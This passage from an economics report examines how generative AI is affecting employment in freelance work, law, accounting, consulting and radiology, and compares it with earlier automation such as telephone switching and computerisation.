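The decline on freelance platforms may therefore foreshadow what happens to employees, but it may also overstate the effect on them, since freelance tasks were the easiest to hand over. Stevens found that among firms buying from freelance marketplaces in early 2022, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of these firms spent nothing on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2025. But clients did not all react at once, and total marketplace spending did not start to shrink until 2024. Some decline was also likely without AI, because a group of firms selected for buying freelance work in early 2022 will include many that needed it only temporarily.

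### Law, accounting and consulting

Law, accounting and consulting firms often employ many graduates to do routine work for a few senior people. AI threatens this routine work most directly, but there is no sign so far of a collapse in employment.

The official figures are too broad to show how the effects differ between individual professions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which uses the US government's household survey, found that employment grew by 4.9% between 2023 and 2026 in management, business and financial occupations, which include accountants and management consultants. It grew by 3.1% in professional occupations, which include lawyers but also nurses, teachers and programmers. Neither figure separates juniors from seniors within a profession.

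Law has the best data on graduates. The National Association for Law Placement reported that 93.4% of the class of 2024 from American law schools had jobs about ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded. But large law firms often choose their recruits two years before they start, so many of these graduates got their offers when chatbots were new. In Denmark, early-career employment in legal work has fallen, though no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others.

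Freelance legal work has grown relative to other work on Upwork. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the share of all posts rose by 0.49 percentage points for corporate and contract law and by 0.41 for international and immigration law. One possible reason is that people draft contracts with AI and then pay lawyers to check them. Demirci and colleagues left law and accounting out of their study because clients cannot legally use a chatbot in place of a qualified lawyer or accountant for some of those jobs.

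Accountants are more exposed to AI than lawyers, and accounting is among the occupations where people most often use Claude to automate tasks. But the number of Americans graduating in accounting was already falling before ChatGPT, and firms complained of shortages, so a fall in the number of young accountants would not necessarily mean that firms wanted fewer of them.

There is even less evidence on consulting, because consultants need no licence and no professional body registers everyone who enters the field. Consulting firms talk about how AI is changing their staffing, but they also sell advice on AI, so their statements are partly advertising.

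Law firms' pyramid structure makes it hard for juniors to benefit when legal work gets cheaper. A team of one partner, two senior lawyers and six juniors might handle 12 cases a year. If AI halved the junior work in each case, the team would need only three juniors. To keep all six busy, it would have to take on 24 cases, which would require a second partner and two more senior lawyers unless AI saved their time as well. Experienced lawyers take years to train, so a shortage of them could hold back junior hiring even if clients wanted much more legal work.

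Hourly billing gives firms a reason to adopt AI slowly. Suppose a junior costs a law firm $100 an hour and is billed to clients at $400. If AI cuts a contract review from ten hours to four, the firm's margin on that review falls from $3,000 to $1,200.

| | Before AI | With AI, billed by the hour | With AI, fixed fee of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,000 | $1,600 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the junior's time | $1,000 | $400 | $400 |
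| **Profit on the review** | **$3,000** | **$1,200** | **$3,600** |

If the firm bills by the hour, it loses $1,800 on the review unless it can sell the six hours to someone else. It gains $600 if it charges a fixed fee. But clients who know how long the work takes with AI will not pay for ten hours indefinitely, and some will do the review themselves.

### Radiology

Demand for radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, has grown since 2016, even though AI has become good at many of the tasks involved. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

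Pay has risen too. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025, put American radiologists' average income at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over those years, so the real gain was roughly 9%. Mousa also reported that radiology training programmes were offering a record number of places.

One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. In a study at three Vancouver hospitals, published in 2013, it took 36% of radiologists' working time. They also advised other doctors, carried out procedures, supervised scans and taught. If AI halved the time spent on reading, a radiologist could do about 22% more work in total, since 1 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.5) ≈ 1.22. If the number of scans grew by 3% a year, seven years of growth would absorb the whole gain.

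Demand for medical scans has been growing for a long time because populations are ageing and doctors order more scans when they are quicker and easier to get. At hospitals that switched from film to digital images in the 2000s, radiologists could read each scan faster, and they ended up with more scans to read.

Regulation, liability and insurance also keep doctors involved. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but most assist a doctor, who still signs the report. A tool that worked alone would need stronger evidence of safety, and its maker or the hospital could be liable for a missed tumour. Insurers pay for a doctor's reading but often pay nothing extra for a reading by software.

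Radiology is an imperfect guide to other professions. Most AI tools in radiology recognise patterns in images and are not generative AI, and many detect only one condition, such as a stroke or a broken bone. Newer models that draft whole reports could save much more time. The supply of radiologists also changes slowly, because training one takes about a decade after university. Radiologists' high pay may reflect a shortage, and AI could still have kept their pay lower than it would otherwise have been.

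### Four features compared

Four features might explain why AI affects some professions more than others. AI should replace people most readily where clients can easily check the output, where lower prices add little demand, where no law requires a qualified person, and where clients buy work by the piece. The table gives a rough judgement of each feature.

| Profession | Is the output easy to check? | Does demand grow when the price falls? | Licensing and liability | How the work is contracted | What has happened |
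|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | Yes, by reading it | Apparently not much | None | By the piece | Clear fall in demand |
| Translators | Only for someone who knows both languages | Unclear | Little, except in courts and hospitals | Often freelance | Fall in demand |
| Graphic designers | Mostly, by eye | Unclear | None | Salary or by the piece | Mixed |
| Software developers | Partly, with automated tests | Perhaps a great deal | Usually little | Mostly salary | Fewer young developers, partial recovery in senior jobs |
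| Accountants | Partly, since figures must reconcile | Limited for audits and tax returns | Strong for audits, weak for bookkeeping | Salary, hourly or fixed fee | Slight fall in freelance share |
| Lawyers | Slowly, by an expert | Perhaps, since many people can't afford one | Strong | Hourly or fixed fee | No clear overall fall |
| Consultants | Rarely, and often months later | Unclear | Weak | By the project | Little reliable evidence |
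| Radiologists | Only with a second expert reading | Yes | Strong | Salary or per scan | More jobs and higher pay |

Writers and radiologists fit the pattern best. A client can judge a blog post in minutes, buy it from anyone and stop buying at any time, but a hospital can't do any of this with a radiologist's reading of a scan.

Translation fits this pattern less well. Many clients evidently decided that a free machine translation was good enough, although a client who can't read Japanese can't tell a good Japanese translation from a bad one and so should be reluctant to trust a machine. Freelance contracting may explain some of the losses, but most American translators and interpreters are employees. Only 32% were self-employed in 2023, according to official figures cited by Slator, a trade publication.

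The four features do not explain at all what happened to video and animation work. A client can judge a video by watching it, nobody needs a licence to make one, and freelancers sell them by the piece, yet this work gained share on Upwork. The most likely reason is that AI still does it poorly, as the tests on complete freelance projects suggested. The four features can affect demand for a type of work only once AI can do it.

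The effects also differ within a profession. Senior and junior developers write the same kind of code for the same employers, but demand has recently grown mostly for senior developers. A licence may protect qualified lawyers but not trainees, because the law requires a qualified lawyer's signature but doesn't require a trainee to write the first draft.

The demand column is also partly circular. Nobody has measured how strongly demand for code or legal advice has responded to price since AI arrived, so the rating for developers relies on the recovery it is supposed to explain. With eight professions and four features, it is easy to find an explanation for each outcome afterwards. A fairer test would be to rate professions that AI is only beginning to affect, such as architecture, and see whether the predictions hold.

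## How does this compare with earlier automation?

Earlier waves of automation eliminated whole occupations without causing lasting mass unemployment. People who held those jobs were often worse off for years, but later generations found other work, much of it in offices. Generative AI affects office work itself, so history is a better guide to how labour markets adjust than to where professionals will find work next.

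### Computers and routine work

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) gives the standard account of how computers changed skilled work. They call a task routine if a programmer can write down the rules for it, as with calculating a payroll or sorting records. Persuading a client and working out why a business is losing money are not routine, because nobody can fully spell out how to do them. On this account, computers should replace people in routine tasks and make analysts and managers more valuable by giving them cheap calculations and records.

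American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this prediction. Computerisation was associated with less routine work and more analysis and problem-solving, even within the same industry or occupation. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that these changes could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this effect came from new tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same.

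Much of the routine office work was in middle-paid clerical jobs, which became scarcer relative to professional jobs and low-paid service jobs, a shift economists call polarisation. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that polarisation probably started decades before the personal computer and intensified after 1980.

Spreadsheets are the best-known case of a tool that cut one kind of office job while a related kind grew. Before the first popular spreadsheet appeared in 1979, changing one assumption in a budget could mean recalculating every page by hand. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerk jobs since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountant jobs. Once it was easy to calculate what would happen if sales fell by 5%, clients and managers asked such questions more often.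 But total US employment grew by about half over those years, so some of the growth in accounting would have happened anyway.

When technology makes work cheaper, demand doesn't always grow enough to preserve jobs. The economist Jason Furman has contrasted accountants with farmers, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Tractors and fertiliser made food much cheaper, but people can only eat so much, and farming's share of American jobs fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2%.

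Automation is no longer limited to routine work. Language models learn from examples, so they can draft a persuasive letter even though nobody can write down the rules for one. AI can now do some of the analysis and communication that computers had made more valuable.

### The telephone operators

The closest historical parallel to the decline in junior hiring is the automation of telephone exchanges. In 1920, operators connected most American calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. This was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed mechanical switches across more than half of its network, which let callers dial numbers themselves.

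Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used differences in when cities switched to dial telephones. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. The main sample covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had begun to switch by 1940.

After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately by 50% to 80%. That removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mainly hired. Because most operators stayed only a few years, Feigenbaum and Gross think the loss may have closed off a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups.

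To find out what happened to the women who were already operators, the researchers followed them from one census to the next, using family trees to trace those who had changed their names on marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that switched were:

- 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, which cut the share who would otherwise have stayed by about a third;
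- 7 points less likely to be working at all, if they had been over 25 at the start;
- about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, if they were still working.

A 1933 government report surveyed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later 51 of them had work, 18 with the telephone company and 33 elsewhere, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

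Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women in other cities, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages fell much. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, and more took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that businesses found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer needed.

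In recent ADP payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations has likewise offset most of the decline in young people's employment in exposed ones. The main uncertainty is the quality of the replacement jobs. A secretary in 1930 earned roughly what a telephone operator had earned, but a graduate who now takes a restaurant job instead of an analyst's job probably earns much less.

The scale is also different. Mechanical switching replaced one task that accounted for about 2% of young women's jobs. In the ADP data, the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI held 57% of young workers' jobs in 2022, although AI can do only part of the work in those jobs.

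### Nearly 200 years of inventions

One occupation could be an exception, so Liu and colleagues looked for a general pattern in American patents and census records going back to 1850. They matched inventions to jobs in three steps:

1. A language model with web search described the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, producing about 14 tasks per occupation.
2. Another model converted every task and every patent summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
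3. The researchers counted a task as exposed to a patent if their vectors were more similar than 95% of the pairs they compared for that decade.

A task's exposure is the share of the period's patents that match it. For example, the method links patents for automatic exchanges to telephone operators and a refrigerator patent to ice dealers.

Liu and colleagues then calculated each occupation's average exposure and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. Suppose two occupations have four tasks each. In one, every task matches 5% of patents. In the other, one task matches 20% and the rest match none. Average exposure is 5% in both, but only in the second is it concentrated in one task. Workers in that occupation can spend more time on the three tasks that machines cannot do.

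Occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher had 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over the following decade. Among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew 6 to 7 points more where exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in particular tasks. This fits the idea that automation can make workers more useful if it takes over only part of their job, but makes them unnecessary if it takes over all of it. The concentration result is less secure because it shrank sharply when the researchers accounted for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involved.

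Similar wording in a patent and a job task doesn't show whether the invention replaces workers or helps them. A patent for a calculating machine matched the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, yet the machine probably made accountants more productive. A language model may also be wrong about what a clerk did in 1870. Its job descriptions for 1940, 1980 and 2010 resembled official ones, but the links between exposure and employment were weaker before 1920, and most of the study's later analysis starts in 1910.

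### From manual to cognitive work

Inventions have gradually shifted towards office work. NBER's summary, *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), reports that the share of patents related to manual tasks fell from about 88% in 1850 to 60% in 2010, while the share related to cognitive tasks rose from 8% to 36%. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) also found that the waves of invention in the 1880s and in the 1920s and 1930s mainly affected manual work, in contrast to the computer era.

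The effect of these inventions on office jobs also changed. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology gained jobs until about 1960, then lost jobs relative to other occupations. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses throughout. Interpersonal tasks had little exposure in any period.

Graduates still did well overall. Between 1910 and 2020, employment in the most educated group of occupations grew about 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated, and technology accounts for about 35% of the difference. AI continues a trend towards automating cognitive work that began well before ChatGPT, but it is much more concentrated on such work than earlier technologies were.

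Liu and colleagues also used their model to project how AI might change the mix of jobs. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes this as a forecast for the next five to ten years. In the baseline projection, demand for middle-skill jobs, such as transport and manufacturing, grows 0.29 to 0.85 percentage points a year faster than demand for various kinds of white-collar work. Over ten years, the gap reaches about 3% to 9%, with technicians and clerical workers losing the most.

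The forecast depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that AI replaces people in cognitive tasks that need less than five years of job-specific preparation and does not affect tasks that need more. Historical data cannot show whether this assumption is right. Experienced professionals will do worse than the forecast implies if AI also takes over tasks that need longer training, and better if it mostly helps people with their work. The forecast is about relative demand, so it doesn't predict that the number of factory jobs will rise.

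### Who bears the cost

Over the past century, older workers lost the most from new technology. Liu and colleagues followed people already in exposed occupations as they aged and found that employment fell most among the oldest. They suggest this happened because older workers' skills were tied to older technology. The benefits of concentrated exposure went mainly to the youngest workers.

Young workers seem to have lost the most from generative AI so far. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations took longer to find new jobs, but did not leave or lose their jobs any faster. Massenkoff and McCrory, by contrast, found no measurable difference in unemployment. Kaymak's finding that the difficulty lies in getting hired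 is, however, consistent with the payroll data.

One explanation is that AI is good at the codified knowledge graduates bring from university, whereas the mechanical loom made a weaver's decades of practice worthless. Another is that the census studies measured what had happened to people after ten years or more, while ChatGPT is four years old. Experienced professionals could still lose out later, particularly if they have to change jobs and find that employers no longer need what they know.

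### Has the mix of jobs changed faster than before?

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, has compared the period since ChatGPT's release with the early years of personal computers and the internet. It uses a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the mix of occupations has moved from its starting point:

*D* = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ⁰|,

where *s*ᵢ⁰ is occupation *i*'s share of employment at the start and *s*ᵢ is its share now. The sum covers all occupations, and halving it avoids counting each move twice, once where a worker leaves and once where a worker arrives.

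| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Analysts | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| **Dissimilarity index** | | | **½ × 10 = 5%** |

At least 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which covers the Budget Lab's findings for the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, reports that the mix of occupations changed slightly faster in that period than after the arrival of computers or the internet. The Budget Lab's original report put the difference from the internet era at about one percentage point. But the change had sped up before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not be the main reason. According to EconoTimes, the Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found that shifts in the mix had not clearly followed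 AI's arrival, and that its measures of AI use had no connection with employment or unemployment.

The comparison is good evidence that AI has not transformed the whole labour market, but the index would miss most of the changes that other studies have found, because it doesn't measure pay or changes within occupations. It stays at zero if a firm replaces five young analysts with five older ones, or if every analyst stops drafting reports and starts checking an AI's drafts. Yet changes within occupations accounted for almost half of the computer-driven shift in demand towards graduates.

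Even a large fall in junior jobs barely moves the index. Young workers in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations held about 4% of all jobs in the ADP data in 2022. If 11% of those jobs shifted to other occupations, the index would rise by less than half a point.

The result also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Millions of people tried ChatGPT within weeks of its release, but personal computers and the internet had no comparable launch. Moving the start of the computer era by a few years, into or out of a recession, could change how the AI era compares with it.

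### Why the statistics lag

Economists expect major technologies to take years to show up in national statistics. In 1987, when many offices already had computers, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did not pick up clearly until the mid-1990s. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of a decade's inventions on employment kept growing for about 50 years.

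The productivity J-curve is one explanation for the delay. A firm has to retrain staff and redesign its procedures before it benefits much from a new technology, and official statistics mostly don't count that effort as output. Suppose 100 employees produce $20 million of work a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI. Measured output falls to $18 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new procedures then make everyone 15% more productive, output rises to $23 million once the ten return to their usual jobs. On a graph, the fall and the larger rise form a rough letter J.

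*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* interprets the Danish evidence as the bottom of a J-curve, since chatbots have changed how people work in Denmark but not their earnings or hours. A technology with small effects would produce the same pattern, and we can tell the two apart only if productivity later rises.

A delay like that would make AI a less likely cause of the early fall in American junior hiring, unless employers cut back in anticipation. Automatic telephone switching cut jobs immediately, but it took over the operator's entire main task on the day a city switched. The chatbots of 2023 could not do an analyst's entire main task.

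| | Telephone switching | Computers | Generative AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks taken over | Connecting calls | Calculation, record-keeping and other work with explicit rules | Part of drafting, coding, research and analysis |
| Speed of adoption | Just over half the US network in two decades | Decades | Very fast among workers, slower and uneven among firms |
| Who bears the cost | Existing operators, especially those over 25 | Mainly middle-paid clerical and production workers | Apparently young people looking for a first job |
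| Delay before effects | None for operators in a city that switched | Years for productivity, decades for some employment effects | Early fall in junior hiring, of disputed cause, and no clear change in the overall mix of jobs |

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* cites research that found workers took up generative AI faster than any earlier technology. Chatbots need no new hardware, and many are free. But Brookings says privacy, liability and security concerns have slowed the use of generative AI in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Redesigning a firm's work may take as long as it did with computers, even if every employee already has the software.

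### New kinds of work

Automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment, partly because new kinds of work have kept appearing. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did jobs that had not existed in 1940. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's list of job titles to find additions such as "conference planner" and "wind turbine technician".

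The 60% figure may overstate how much work was new, because a new title sometimes describes an old job that has become more specialised. The change also took 78 years, which at a constant rate means about 1.2% of jobs turned into new kinds of work each year. The loss of young people's jobs in occupations exposed to AI is so far small by comparison. But if AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs within five years, new work would have to appear nearly twice as fast as in the past to replace them.

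Autor and colleagues found that new work appeared in occupations where inventions increased the value of what the occupation produced, and appeared more slowly where inventions automated its tasks. Over the past four decades, automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while the effect of inventions that create demand has not grown.

Where new work appears matters even more for professionals. Between 1940 and 1980, it appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since 1980, most of it has been in highly paid professional occupations, with some in low-paid services. AI can therefore do the most in the part of the economy that has recently produced the best new jobs.

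### How far can we rely on history?

A literature review, *Technology and jobs* (2022), found little evidence that technology had caused widespread unemployment over the centuries, although job losses could be significant. It also found no evidence that information and communication technology had destroyed more jobs than it created through new tasks and higher incomes. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the usual argument from this history, that technology destroys particular jobs without permanently reducing the total demand for labour, but leaves open whether AI will do the same.

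In each earlier wave of automation, people moved to tasks that machines could not do. Farm workers went into factories, and young women who might have been telephone operators learned to type. When computers took over much of the typing and filing, offices hired more people to analyse and advise. If AI can do both the old tasks and the new ones, workers will no longer be able to adapt in this way.

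The strongest reply is that machines have been taking over cognitive work for about 60 years, and the professions grew throughout. Professionals also do many things that AI does badly or that clients want from a person. Bryan Seegmiller, one of Liu's co-authors, told Kellogg Insight that he expected interpersonal work to remain mostly safe. An accountant with cheap AI might spend more time helping clients make decisions. The number of accountants employed would then depend on how much advice clients want to buy, which nobody knows.

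Economic theory also suggests that people will still have work. Even if AI were better at everything, computing power would be limited, so it would make sense to use AI where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. But this doesn't determine what the remaining work would pay. If an AI agent can do an hour of an analyst's work for $5, few clients will pay an analyst $50 for it, and the analyst may have to move to less skilled work to earn more than $5.

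Past adjustments also depended on time and a growing economy. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women had more trouble replacing the lost operator jobs in manufacturing cities and in cities hit hard by the Great Depression. Employers in the United States are hiring slowly now, which should make it harder for graduates to move into other fields, whatever caused the slowdown. Retraining also takes years. A young woman in 1930 could learn to type knowing that offices would need typists for decades, but a student choosing a profession today can't be nearly as confident about what AI will leave for people to do when they graduate.
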